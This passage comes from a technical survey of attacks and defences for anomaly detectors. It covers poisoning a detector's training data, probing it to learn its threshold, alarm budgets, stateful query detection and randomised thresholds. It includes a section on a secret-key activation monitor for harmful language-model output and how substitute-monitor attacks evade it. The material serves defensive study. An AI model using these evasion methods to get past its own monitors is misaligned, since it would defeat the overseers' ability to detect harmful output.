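If the detector keeps all its data, the first planted point is one of n + 1 and moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The next moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i planted points, the total movement in radii is

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

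The inequality holds because each term 1/(n + j) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + j − 1 and n + j, and those areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln n. The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to move the centre by D radii, which grows exponentially with D.

Keeping everything makes the detector slow to follow real changes, so in practice defenders use a window of fixed size n. Something has to leave the window whenever a new point enters. Under the "average-out" rule, the detector removes the weight of one average point, which means it only has to store the centre c. The update is

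c′ = c + (x − c)/n.

A point planted at the edge lies one radius r from the centre c, so each planted point moves the centre by r/n, regardless of how many came before. After i planted points, the centre has moved i/n radii.

For n = 1,000, the attacker needs approximately this many points:

| Required movement, in radii | All data kept, at least | Fixed window, average-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
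| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping all the data gives strong protection against distant attacks but almost none against close ones. This matters because the attacks in Kloft and Laskov's web traffic were close. Of 20 kinds of exploit, none was more than 0.18 radii outside the ball.

Other rules for removing points from the window don't help much. Removing a random point gives the same movement on average. Removing the oldest point, as the usual sliding window does, can be worse, although Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as essentially equivalent to average-out. At first, each planted point replaces an old normal point near the original centre, rather than a point at the current average, which has already moved. With the same attack and n = 1,000, the attacker then needs only about 1,160 points to move the centre two radii. In the long run, the centre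 moves about twice as fast as under average-out.

An attacker can still move the centre when each new point replaces its nearest neighbour, although this rule seems safer because a cluster of planted points would mostly replace one another. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations with n = 100, the centre moved in proportion to the number of planted points. It moved slowly in two dimensions, but in 100 dimensions it moved faster than under average-out. They also attacked a detector that used this rule and was fitted on 250 real web requests. The centre moved at about half the average-out rate, and every exploit got through after the attacker had overwritten at most 35% of the window, or about 88 requests.

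### When normal traffic pulls the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. On a working server, most requests are normal, and they pull the centre back. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise an independent normal request. When the centre has moved D radii, a planted point moves it forward by 1/n radii. A normal request lies on average at the original centre, so it moves the centre back by D/n. The average position after i points in total, planted and normal, therefore follows

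E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + ν/n − (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ)/n.

The movement stops when the two terms balance, which gives an expected ceiling of

ν / (1 − ν).

With ν = 10%, the attacker can move the centre at most 0.11 radii on average. For n = 1,000, the centre covers more than 90% of that distance within 3,000 requests, about 300 of them planted, and after that more poison only holds it in place. To move the centre D radii on average, the attacker would need to supply D/(1 + D) of all traffic. Moving it two radii would therefore take two thirds of all traffic, however long the attack continues.

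This limit applies to the average, and individual runs fluctuate around it. Kloft and Laskov's variance bound implies a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.025 radii in this example. That is far too small for an attack that needs two radii to succeed, but one that needs 0.13 might succeed if the attacker watches the centre and waits until it has moved far enough.

The real exploits needed much less than two radii. Kloft and Laskov calculate from their distances that the attacker would have to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated one of the attacks, on a Microsoft web server, for which the calculated share was 15.2%. It failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. An attacker would have to send a great many requests to supply 15% of a popular site's traffic, but one infected machine might be enough on a quiet internal server.

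The ceiling depends on several assumptions. In the published version, Kloft and Laskov state that the detector starts from purely harmless data and that the radius never changes. They argue that operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at false alarms, and that updating it automatically would let attackers poison it too. The model also assumes that the average of normal requests never changes, so it leaves out the drift that makes retraining necessary.

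The simple ceiling also assumes, unrealistically, that the detector accepts every normal request even after the centre has moved. As the ball moves, some normal requests fall outside it, and the detector discards them. They no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker can move it faster, which pushes out more normal requests. If the ball moves far enough, the detector learns only from the attacker's requests, and the ceiling no longer applies.

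Kloft and Laskov deal with this by adding a limit α on the false-positive rate. If the rate passes α, the detector stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state. The expected ceiling is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν = 10% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.117 radii, barely above the 0.111 of the simpler model. Halting prevents the runaway, so roughly the same ceiling still holds when the detector can reject normal requests, but it doesn't lower the ceiling. In their web experiments, Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% a reasonable limit, high enough to avoid halting the detector over minor poisoning. However, they measured the rate on 500 held-out requests, where 0.5% is only two or three alarms.

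### Slow poisoning of a network detector

PCA, which did well in the water-treatment study, can fail in a different way from a centroid detector. It finds the directions in which the data vary most, treats variation along them as normal, and scores an input by its distance from them. An attacker can therefore try to make the direction of a planned attack look like one of normal variation.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied this attack on a detector for unusual traffic flows across a backbone network. The attacker plans to flood one route with traffic without raising an alarm. While the detector is learning, the attacker sends extra traffic along that route so that large swings there seem ordinary. If the detector retrains every week, the attacker can start with small amounts and increase them gradually.

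Suppose, for example, that normal traffic has a standard deviation of 3 along its main direction of variation and 1 along the attacker's route. The detector keeps only the main direction and raises an alarm when traffic on the route is more than three standard deviations above its mean. Each week, it refits everything on the latest week's data. The attacker raises traffic on the route exactly to the current threshold in 10% of the measurements.

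The threshold starts at 3, rises to 4.2, 5.2, 6.0 and 6.7 over the first four refits, and reaches 9.9 after the tenth. The attacker's traffic never raises an alarm because it never passes that week's threshold. At the eleventh refit, the variance along the route exceeds 9, the variance of the main direction. The route then becomes the main direction, so a flood along it gets a score near zero.

A defence needs estimates that a minority of extreme values can't move far. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the variance used to choose the directions with a measure based on the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data from their median. In the example, if this measure is scaled to match the standard deviation on clean data, it rises from 1 to only about 1.14, however large the attacker's bursts are, so the route never becomes the main direction. A threshold set at the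 median plus three of these deviations never exceeds about 3.6.

Rubinstein and colleagues also replaced the original threshold rule, which suited prediction errors that follow a bell curve, with one based on the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. The choice matters a great deal for rare alarms. If the two distributions have the same median absolute deviation, one input in a thousand exceeds a score of about 3.1 under a bell curve and about 6.0 under a Laplace distribution. The higher threshold misses attacks for no benefit if the errors follow a bell curve, but the lower one produces many more false alarms than planned if they have heavy tails.

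Poisoning significantly distorted the ordinary detector but had little effect on the robust one, which also kept a much better balance between false alarms and missed attacks. However, a robust estimate can't distinguish an attacker's bursts from a legitimate minority of unusual traffic, such as backups that run 10% of the time, so it may treat both as abnormal. It also breaks down as planted data approach half of the total.

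PCA can tolerate accidental contamination and still be vulnerable to an attacker who understands it, so these findings are consistent with its small loss in the water-treatment study. Ozbek and colleagues injected recorded attacks without choosing them to turn PCA's main directions, and they set the threshold again on clean data after each refit. They say they didn't test worst-case poisoning.

### When to retrain, freeze or roll back

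Retraining on a fixed schedule gives the attacker regular opportunities to influence the detector, so the defender should retrain only for a reason. The best reason is a change in the false-positive rate on recent inputs known to be normal. The defender should also cache new data before the detector learns from it. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough data to estimate the false-positive rate confidently. Retraining less often gives the defender time to measure that rate and inspect the new data, but it doesn't lower the ceiling of ν/(1 − ν).

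The defender can reduce how far an attacker can shift the ball by limiting how much any one source contributes to the training data. To keep out an attack 0.18 radii beyond the ball, the defender has to hold the attacker's share below about 15%. If no user can supply more than 1%, the attacker needs at least 15 accounts to reach that share. The limit helps when accounts are hard to get, but much less when the detector identifies users only by network address.

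The defender should freeze learning when the cached data would push the false-positive rate past a preset limit. If the normal rate is 0.1% and the limit is 0.5%, 1,000 known normal inputs aren't enough, because a true rate of 0.5% would produce five or more alarms only about 56% of the time. With 10,000 independent inputs, the defender can freeze at 25 alarms. The chance of freezing when the rate is normal is then less than one in ten thousand, and so is the chance of failing to freeze when the rate has risen to 0.5%. The count should include only inputs known to be normal. Otherwise an attacker can send junk to set off alarms and keep the detector frozen until it is out of date.

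Slow poisoning calls for comparing each new detector with the original clean one, as well as with yesterday's. Suppose an attacker who faces no opposing traffic sends 50 planted points a day to a detector with a window of 1,000. Under average-out, the centre moves 0.05 radii a day and covers two radii in 40 days. A rule that allows up to 0.1 radii of movement per day is never triggered. The same limit on total movement since the last inspected version stops the attack on the third day. Legitimate drift will eventually reach the limit too, and someone must then inspect the new data before resetting the reference point.

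A defender who checks only that false positives stay under a limit won't notice if the detector has started to accept attacks. After each refit, the defender should also run stored attacks through the new version. If the new version misses an attack that the old one caught, the defender should keep the old one running and look for the training data that caused the change.

Rolling the detector back by one version may not be enough, because a slow attack could have begun months earlier. The defender needs to keep old versions, including one fitted on inspected data, and a record of which data went into each. After finding suspicious data, the defender can return to the last version fitted before that data arrived and refit from there, leaving out the source it came from.

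Carnerero-Cano and colleagues recommend adjusting hyperparameters as threats change, while Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed so that nobody can poison it. The defender can follow both pieces of advice by using only trusted data, including labelled attacks, to change settings, and never letting the live stream change them automatically.

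## Limiting what an attacker learns by probing the detector

An attacker who can't change a detector's settings may still be able to learn them from the detector's responses. How much each response reveals is another setting the defender chooses.

### What each response reveals

A full score reveals the most. Suppose the web server's detector has one centre c and D features, and returns the score of every request. The attacker sends a request at the origin, which scores s₀, then one that differs only in feature i, by an amount t, which scores sᵢ. Both scores are distances to c, so

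cᵢ = (s₀² − sᵢ² + t²) / 2t.

Doing this for each feature reveals the whole centre after D + 1 requests, or 101 for 100 features. Rounding the scores to one decimal place doesn't help much, because with a large enough t the error in each feature is still at most about 0.1.

If the detector returns only an alarm or no alarm, each request gives the attacker one bit. With D features, D + 1 points on the surface of a ball are enough to determine its centre and radius. Finding each point by repeated halving takes about ten requests. For 100 features, the attacker therefore needs about 1,010 requests, ten times as many as if the detector returned scores.

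A delayed block can reveal less than an immediate one. Suppose the defender reviews an account once a week and blocks it if any request raised an alarm. If the requests lie along a single line, the attacker learns only whether the week's highest score passed the threshold, which is no more than one request with an immediate answer would reveal. Halving the range that could contain the threshold ten times therefore takes ten weeks. If the defender instead reports the result of every request at the end of the week, the attacker can narrow the range about as much in three weeks, because nine evenly spaced requests each week divide the remaining range into ten parts.

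An attacker who can't see a detector's output can probe it only by watching for consequences, such as a password change soon after an attack. But blocking a request shows the sender that it was blocked, so the output can be completely hidden only when the alarms go to an operator who acts later.

### How many queries an attacker needs

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) sets out the general problem. The attacker has an ideal attack, such as the spam message with the best sales pitch, and each change makes it less useful by some amount. The attacker tries to find the most useful version that the classifier accepts, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. This doesn't require learning the whole decision boundary.

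They solve the problem for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and flag an input if the total passes a threshold. The attacker starts with one flagged message and one accepted message, and turns the first into the second one feature at a time. The feature that flips the verdict must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then measures how much each of the other features must change to flip the verdict, which gives their relative weights, and alters the feature that lowers the total most for the effort required.

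Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs, are harder for the attacker. Finding out whether such a feature matters at all is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If every change is equally hard to make, the attacker can still evade the detector with at most twice as many changes as necessary.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the theory to detectors whose accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted points stays inside the region. The result covers the centroid detector with k = 1, which accepts a single ball, but generally not with more centres, because two separate balls do not form a convex region.

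Their method tests whether the detector accepts anything within a given distance of the ideal attack. The attacker samples the accepted region by a random walk, querying the detector at each step. If no sample is close enough, the attacker cuts the region through the middle of the samples and keeps the side nearer the ideal attack, which usually removes at least a third of the volume. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about D cuts, D samples per cut and D³ steps per sample, or D⁵ queries.

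For 100 features, D⁵ is ten billion, so a polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. The attacker in the earlier example needed only about 1,010 queries because they knew the region was a ball. Keeping the type of detector secret therefore gives some protection, although relying on that secrecy would go against Kerckhoffs's principle.

The opposite case, in which the flagged region is convex, can be far harder for the attacker. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the attacker is minimizing straight-line distance, getting within 10% of the minimum with 100 features can take more than 10³⁷ queries. But an anomaly detector usually encloses the normal data, which gives the attacker the easier case.

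These query counts assume that the attacker knows the features, can query any point, and gets an exact answer from a detector that never changes. Lowd and Meek call their assumptions an idealisation. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real query has to be an actual email or request, and that constructing one with chosen feature values is generally difficult. The counts also give every query equal weight, whether or not it raises an alarm.

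### The alarm budget

Queries that trigger alarms usually harm an attacker more than other queries, because they can lead to a suspended account. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) compare the attacker's task to a puzzle: find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break. Each broken egg corresponds to an alarm.

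Suppose the attacker has one accepted request and one flagged request, and divides the line between them into 1,000 equal intervals, one of which contains the threshold. If alarms have no consequences, the attacker can find that interval in 10 queries by repeatedly halving the range. If the first alarm ends access, the attacker has to start at the accepted end and move up one interval at a time, which takes up to 999 queries.

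If the second alarm ends access, 45 queries are enough. The attacker moves up in steps of 45, 44, 43 intervals and so on until the first alarm, then returns to the last accepted point and moves up one interval at a time. In general, with q queries and a alarms, the last of which ends access, the attacker can tell apart

C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, a)

intervals. This follows because the first query leaves q − 1 queries and either a − 1 alarms or a alarms, and the attacker can distinguish as many intervals as these two cases allow together. For a = 2, the sum is 991 with 44 queries and 1,036 with 45.

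A small budget also locks out honest users. The last column below shows how many would lose access if each sent 1,000 requests and the detector had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors.

| Alarm that ends access | Queries the attacker needs, at most | Honest users who lose access |
|---|---|---|
| First | 999 | 63% |
| Second | 45 | 26% |
| Third | 19 | 8% |
| Fourth | 13 | 2% |
| Fifth | 11 | 0.4% |
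| None | 10 | 0% |

Any alarm budget that most honest users would tolerate barely slows the attacker. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, ending access at the first alarm would lock out only 1% of honest users, but the detector would miss more attacks. The attacker may also need less precision. Finding which of 20 intervals on the line contains the detector's boundary takes at most 19 queries, even if only one alarm is allowed.

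Existing attacks on image classifiers did little to limit the alarms they raised. In several that Debenedetti and colleagues measured, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of queries. Redesigned versions, which accepted more queries overall in order to have fewer flagged, reduced alarms by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the median number of flagged queries fell from 172 to 79, while the total rose only from 225 to 311.

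Other versions needed hundreds of times more queries overall, and Debenedetti and colleagues think they are probably impractical. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) likewise objects that attacks designed only to avoid alarms can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. It proposes attacks that take both kinds of query into account.

In the example with 1,000 intervals, if each alarm adds a penalty equal to 100 ordinary queries to the attacker's query count, the one-alarm plan totals up to 1,099 and the two-alarm plan only 245. If the penalty is 10,000, the one-alarm plan has the lower total. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that an alarm there is 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query. A defender who makes the penalty for alarms very large should therefore also limit ordinary queries.

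### New accounts and copied detectors

An attacker can reset the budget by opening a new account. Five accounts that each end at the first alarm give the attacker the same information as one that ends at the fifth, so 11 queries are enough again. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that, if a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, the original attack on the image detector would need about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12. The budget protects the detector only to the extent that accounts are hard to get, so it is better to tie it to a verified employee or payment card than to an email address.

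An attacker with a copy of the detector may not need to query the real one. An attacker who has estimated the centre from similar normal data, as Kloft and Laskov describe, only has to learn the radius. That takes about 10 queries instead of 1,010, or none if the attacker aims well inside it. Debenedetti and colleagues note that attacks built on a copy have had limited success against the original. Training the copy on the real detector's outputs could make it more accurate, but the attacker would also need flagged examples, which use up the alarm budget.

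### Choosing query limits and responses

The defender can set a query limit, like a threshold, from the behaviour of honest users. If 99.9% of honest users send fewer than 200 requests a day, a limit of 200 inconveniences one user in a thousand, and an attacker who sees only alarms needs about six days to learn the ball. Limits on public platforms are often much looser. Debenedetti and colleagues report that Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and that Facebook users could put 1,000 photos in an album.

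A limit works best if the defender changes the settings, using trusted data, before the attacker has finished learning them.

Giving less detailed responses does little harm to honest users who don't need the detail. A web server, for example, can send anomaly scores only to its operators, who need them to investigate alarms, and tell users only whether a request was accepted or refused. Delaying the refusal slows the attacker further, but also lets real attacks do damage in the meantime. The defender has to decide whether that damage would be worse than letting the attacker learn from an immediate refusal.

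### Detectors that store past queries

An attacker searching for the threshold often sends similar queries, and a detector can use this similarity to recognise the search. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting such searches by storing past queries. Their detector converts each query into a list of numbers and measures its distance from stored queries. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, it raises an alarm when the distance is too small.

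In the example with 1,000 intervals, suppose the detector rejects any query within 50 intervals of a stored one. The first four halvings pass, but the fifth query would be only 31 intervals from its neighbours. The attacker therefore knows the threshold to within about 63 intervals instead of one. That may still be enough, since the best accepted point is at most about 6% of the range below the threshold.

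*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a common rule that averages the distance to k stored queries from the same account. Averaging prevents a single accidental duplicate from setting off an alarm, but the detector can't react until it has stored k queries. With k = 50, an attacker could finish ten halvings without risk of detection. The rule is better suited to detecting attacks on image classifiers, which typically take hundreds or thousands of queries.

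The defender also has to choose whose queries to compare. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes four detectors with memory. Some keep a separate store of past queries for each account, while others, including Blacklight, share one store among all users. A shared store still works when the attacker switches accounts, but a store of a million queries has a thousand times as many chances of an accidental match as a store of a thousand. If a single match triggers the detector, keeping the same false-positive rate requires a threshold strict enough that two queries match by accident about a thousand times less often.

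Some honest users constantly send similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) gives the example of still images from a security camera. A random sample of single queries would hide the repetition, so validation data for this threshold must consist of whole query histories from honest users, including the most repetitive ones.

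A defender who tunes a similarity threshold only on standard attacks will overestimate how well it works. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight and similar defences reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0% in early results, but those attacks relied on highly similar queries. The paper in which Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed keeping a query history had already introduced attacks meant to bypass it. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that newer adaptive attacks can adjust their queries to stay outside the similarity threshold, and that some known attacks bypass Blacklight.

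A detector can also look for queries near its own boundary, as the 2026 paper on stateful detection describes for classifiers. In a ten-query binary search for the threshold, the last six queries lie within about 3% of the range from it. If 1% of honest requests fell that close, independently of one another, a set of ten would contain six or more such requests about twice in ten billion sets. An attacker could hide the pattern by sending ordinary requests in between, but this would use up the query limit faster.

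### Secret keys

A defender can use a secret key to keep some information from an attacker who knows how the detector works. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) applies this idea to monitoring a language model for harmful responses. The provider uses the key to draw a random direction for the model's internal activations at each of several layers. It then fine-tunes the model so that activations point towards these directions during harmful responses and away from them during harmless ones, with a penalty for changing what the model writes.

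The monitor's score is a weighted average of how closely the activations align with the secret directions. The provider sets the threshold by applying the quantile rule to harmless responses. An attacker may know all of this and have the original model, but can build only a substitute monitor with a different key. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so there is no obvious reason an attack fitted to one key would work against another.

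Aremu and colleagues tested a keyed monitor with an automated attack optimised against substitute monitors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, three monitors without keys missed 79% to 93% of the harmful responses, while the keyed monitor missed an average of 37%. One of the three, a probe trained on the same data and layers as the keyed monitor, missed 93%, which suggests that the key made the difference. Every selected attack escaped when the attacker's key matched the real one, but only because the experiment had kept the attacks that did so and discarded the rest.

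Optimising against four different keys at once didn't seem to help the attacker. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates escaped all four monitors, and 6 of those also escaped a fifth. That is again about 37%, though with 16 cases the true rate could be from 18% to 61%.

The key helps less if the attacker can choose whether to adapt. When the same automated attack ignored the monitor, the keyed monitor missed 68% of harmful responses, so an attacker would do better not to use a substitute. If the attacker picks the more successful version in each case, the miss rate is 68% with a key and 88% to 93% without one. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of prompts, but it suggests that the key reduces evasion by about a quarter rather than by more than half.

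Aremu and colleagues test attackers who can query the language model without limit but never see the monitor's decisions, and explicitly exclude those who can query the monitor itself. If the provider blocked every flagged response immediately, users would see those decisions, and the experiments don't show how long the key would stay useful then. Replacing a leaked key would require fine-tuning the model again, so the provider can't change it as easily as a password. The provider could also randomise the threshold, but how much that helps depends on how the attacker responds.

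### Reusing the validation set

The defender's own tuning similarly leaks information from the validation set into the detector's settings. Each time the defender uses one candidate's result to choose the next, the settings fit that set's random quirks more closely. This can cause much more overfitting than picking the best-scoring of many unrelated candidates.

Suppose a validation set has 500 normal requests and 500 attacks, and the defender has 500 yes-or-no signals that are pure noise. The best single signal will be right on about 55% of the set by luck. If the defender reverses every signal that was right less than half the time, then combines them all by majority vote, their small lucky advantages add up. The combined detector will be right on about 71% of the validation set, but still on only 50% of new inputs.

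Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to slow this leak. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, answers the defender's questions about a validation set that the defender can't inspect. For each question, such as what a candidate's miss rate is, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the hidden set. If the two are close, it returns the training average. Otherwise it returns the hidden average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget is used up.

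Noise also blurs the comparison itself, so the answers depend very little on any one hidden example. With n hidden examples and noise of scale σ, replacing one of them changes the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of

e^(2B / σn).

Settings chosen from such answers can't adapt much to individual examples, which is how Dwork and colleagues guarantee that the answers generalise to new data from the same source. Questions on which the two sets agree don't count against the budget, so the defender may be able to ask far more than B questions.

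The method suits error rates, which are averages, but needs more data than most defenders have. Keeping the factor at e (about 2.7) with a budget of ten requires noise of scale 20/n, where n is the number of inputs averaged. With 50 labelled attacks, the noise scale is 40 percentage points, which would make a measured miss rate useless. The defender would need 200,000 normal inputs to measure a 0.1% false-positive rate with noise a tenth that size. The defender should also compare the hidden set with a second open set rather than with the training data, because the overly optimistic results on the training data would soon exhaust the budget.

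A defender with less data can more simply count how often the validation set has influenced a choice and replace the set after a fixed number of rounds. Fresh normal inputs are usually easy to collect, so the defender can save the scarce labelled attacks for the few decisions that need them. Neither a fresh set nor Thresholdout accounts for an adaptive attacker, because both rely on future inputs coming from the same source as the validation data.

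## Choosing the threshold for an attacker who responds to it

Limits on probing slow an attacker down, but a patient attacker may still learn the threshold, so the defender benefits from one that does well even when the attacker knows it. Recorded attacks don't change with the threshold, so the defender has to work out which attack would gain the attacker most at each candidate threshold, then pick the threshold with the smallest loss under that attack.

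Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm commits to its output before another. Here the defender commits to a threshold t, and the attacker sees it and then chooses an attack a. If F(t) is the cost of false alarms, D(a, t) the damage and G(a, t) the attacker's gain, the defender solves

min over t of F(t) + D(a\*, t), where a\* maximises G(a, t).

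If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the usual convention is to assume the attacker picks the one that harms the defender least. This assumption is less generous to the defender than it sounds, because a tiny change in the defender's settings is normally enough to break the tie in the defender's favor.

### A worked example

Suppose the share of normal inputs that score above t is e^(−t), and a day's false alarms cost 1000e^(−t). The detector stops any attack that scores above t before it does harm. An attacker who stays just below t does damage 50t and gains the same amount, since a higher threshold leaves room for a stronger attack. The defender's loss is then

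L(t) = 1000e^(−t) + 50t.

| Threshold t | False-positive rate | Cost of false alarms | Damage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 368 | 50 | 418 |
| 2 | 14% | 135 | 100 | 235 |
| 3.0 | 5% | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 18 | 200 | 218 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 300 | 302 |

Raising the threshold t reduces false alarms at a rate of 1000e^(−t) and increases damage at a rate of 50. The two rates are equal when e^(−t) = 1/20, so the best threshold is ln 20, or about 3.0.

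Suppose every past attack scored 6. A defender who tunes on those attacks sets the threshold just below 6, catches them all with a false-positive rate of 0.25%, and expects to lose about 2.5 a day. If the attacker responds to that threshold, the defender loses about 302 a day.

The best threshold depends on the estimated losses from false alarms and attacks. If false alarms cause a loss of Ce^(−t) at threshold t and the attacker causes damage of dt, the best threshold is ln(C/d), which gives a false-positive rate of d/C and a total loss of d(1 + ln(C/d)). The table shows what happens when a defender assumes d is 50 and sets the threshold at 3.0, but the true value of d is different.

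| True damage per unit of t | Best threshold | Loss at the best threshold | Loss at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 31 | 65 |
| 25 | 3.7 | 117 | 125 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 330 | 350 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 847 | 1,548 |

A rough estimate is good enough here, since being off by a factor of two adds only about 6% to the loss. Being off by a factor of ten, however, roughly doubles it.

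The best threshold also depends on what an attack costs the attacker. If that cost is 125, a threshold of 2.5 leaves nothing to gain, because the strongest attack that passes is worth exactly 125. The attacker then does not attack, and the defender loses only 82, from false alarms. A defender who considered only damage would have chosen a threshold of 3.0 and lost 200.

### Thresholds that change with time

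The same attack can do more harm at some times than at others. Contaminated water, for example, reaches more people when demand is high. *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection* (Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) divides a day into 144 ten-minute steps and lets the defender set a separate threshold for each. The attacker knows all the thresholds, chooses a start time and one of six strengths of contamination, and continues until the detector raises an alarm.

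Their detector forecasts a water-quality measurement and adds up the forecasting errors over time. A stronger attack builds up error faster, and a lower threshold takes less time to reach, so both shorten the delay before the alarm. If tᵢ is the threshold at step i, the defender's loss is

BN + A Σ FP(tᵢ) + Σ D(i, m).

N is the number of times the threshold changes, and B is the cost of each change. A is the cost of investigating a false alarm, and FP(tᵢ) is the chance of a false alarm at step i. D(i, m) is the total damage from an attack of strength m at step i, from its start until the alarm.

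Finding the best fixed threshold is easy, since the defender can try each candidate against every start time and strength. Trying every schedule is hopeless, because even ten candidate thresholds allow 10¹⁴⁴ schedules. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore split the problem:

1. Choose a cap P on the damage that any attack may do.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find the cheapest thresholds that keep every attack within the cap. At each step, this requires knowing only the previous threshold and how long an attack of each strength could already have been running unnoticed.
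3. Repeat for every possible cap, and keep the one for which P plus the cost of its thresholds is smallest.

The list of caps is finite because there are finitely many start times, delays and strengths. The running time grows polynomially with the number of steps, but each additional attack strength raises the exponent.

The test of the method used six weeks of normal measurements from a US water utility, with simulated attacks. Each false alarm had a cost of 10, and each threshold change had a cost of 1.

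| | Best fixed threshold | Time-varying thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the best response | 144.00 | 120.00 |
| False alarms and threshold changes | 78.45 | 67.72 |
| Total loss | 222.45 | 187.72 |

The time-varying schedule reduces the loss by 16%. It lowers the threshold to 0.4 at one point and raises it to 16.4 when demand is low, whereas the fixed threshold is 0.90 all day. Both damage and false alarms fall because the defender no longer keeps the detector sensitive at hours when an attack would achieve little.

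Over 42 simulated days, the average loss was within 5% of the calculated loss. But the six weeks of data also cover 42 days, so the simulations probably reused the forecaster's training data, which makes the agreement less impressive.

The saving also depends on the assumed costs and disappears once each threshold change costs 13.5 or more. An earlier paper, *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016), used hourly steps, a single kind of attack and different costs. In that setup, the loss fell by 24%, from 181.86 to 138.88.

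### Randomised thresholds

If the threshold is fixed, the attacker knows exactly how strong an attack can be and still pass. The defender can instead publish a probability for each possible threshold and use those probabilities to draw one at random for each attempt.

In the worked example, suppose the threshold is 2.5 half the time and 5 the other half. An attack just under 2.5 always passes and does damage of 125. An attack just under 5 does damage of 250 when it passes, but it passes only half the time, so its expected damage is also 125. Any attack in between has lower expected damage. False alarms add 44 on average, for a total loss of 169. That is 15% below the loss with the best fixed threshold, and the false-positive rate also falls, from 5% to 4.4%.

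The damage is lower because the attacker holds back. A fixed threshold of 3.1 would have the same 4.4% false-positive rate but allow damage of 156. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný point out in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* that this undermines the standard technique of filling a dent in a ROC curve by alternating between two thresholds. Analysts who use it assume that the mixture behaves like a single threshold between the two, which is not true when the attacker responds.

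The running example is password guessing. The attacker decides how many passwords to try per second, and the defender decides how many attempts per second trigger an inspection. A threshold that is too high lets the attacker guess quickly, while one that is too low causes many false alarms from users who have forgotten their passwords. An attacker who gets caught loses the use of an IP address.

Lisý and colleagues calculated the best strategies for ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system, assuming equal numbers of attackers who respond to the threshold and attackers who don't. Over 34 of these curves, randomising the threshold reduced the defender's expected loss by 5% to 20% compared with the best fixed threshold, and by 15% on average. In one example, the defender used a high threshold 54% of the time, but used lower ones often enough that the attacker reduced the attack's intensity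 by more than half. Randomising between just two thresholds also reduced the loss substantially. However, these calculations used assumed losses, and nobody observed whether real attackers would hold back.

The saving averaged only 9% when both sides chose at the same time. The solution is then a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The defender does better by publishing the probabilities first and keeping only the individual draw secret, because a credible chance of a low threshold discourages strong attacks.

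*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio) works out the exact probabilities for a game in which the attacker and defender choose simultaneously. The attacker keeps the reward from an attack even when caught, but being caught subtracts a penalty c from the attacker's payoff and adds it to the defender's. The paper proves that the defender loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward. The detector's score should therefore measure an input's value to an attacker, which may differ from how unusual the input is.

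If the possible rewards are r₁ < r₂ < …, the defender sets the threshold at rᵢ with probability

(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c,

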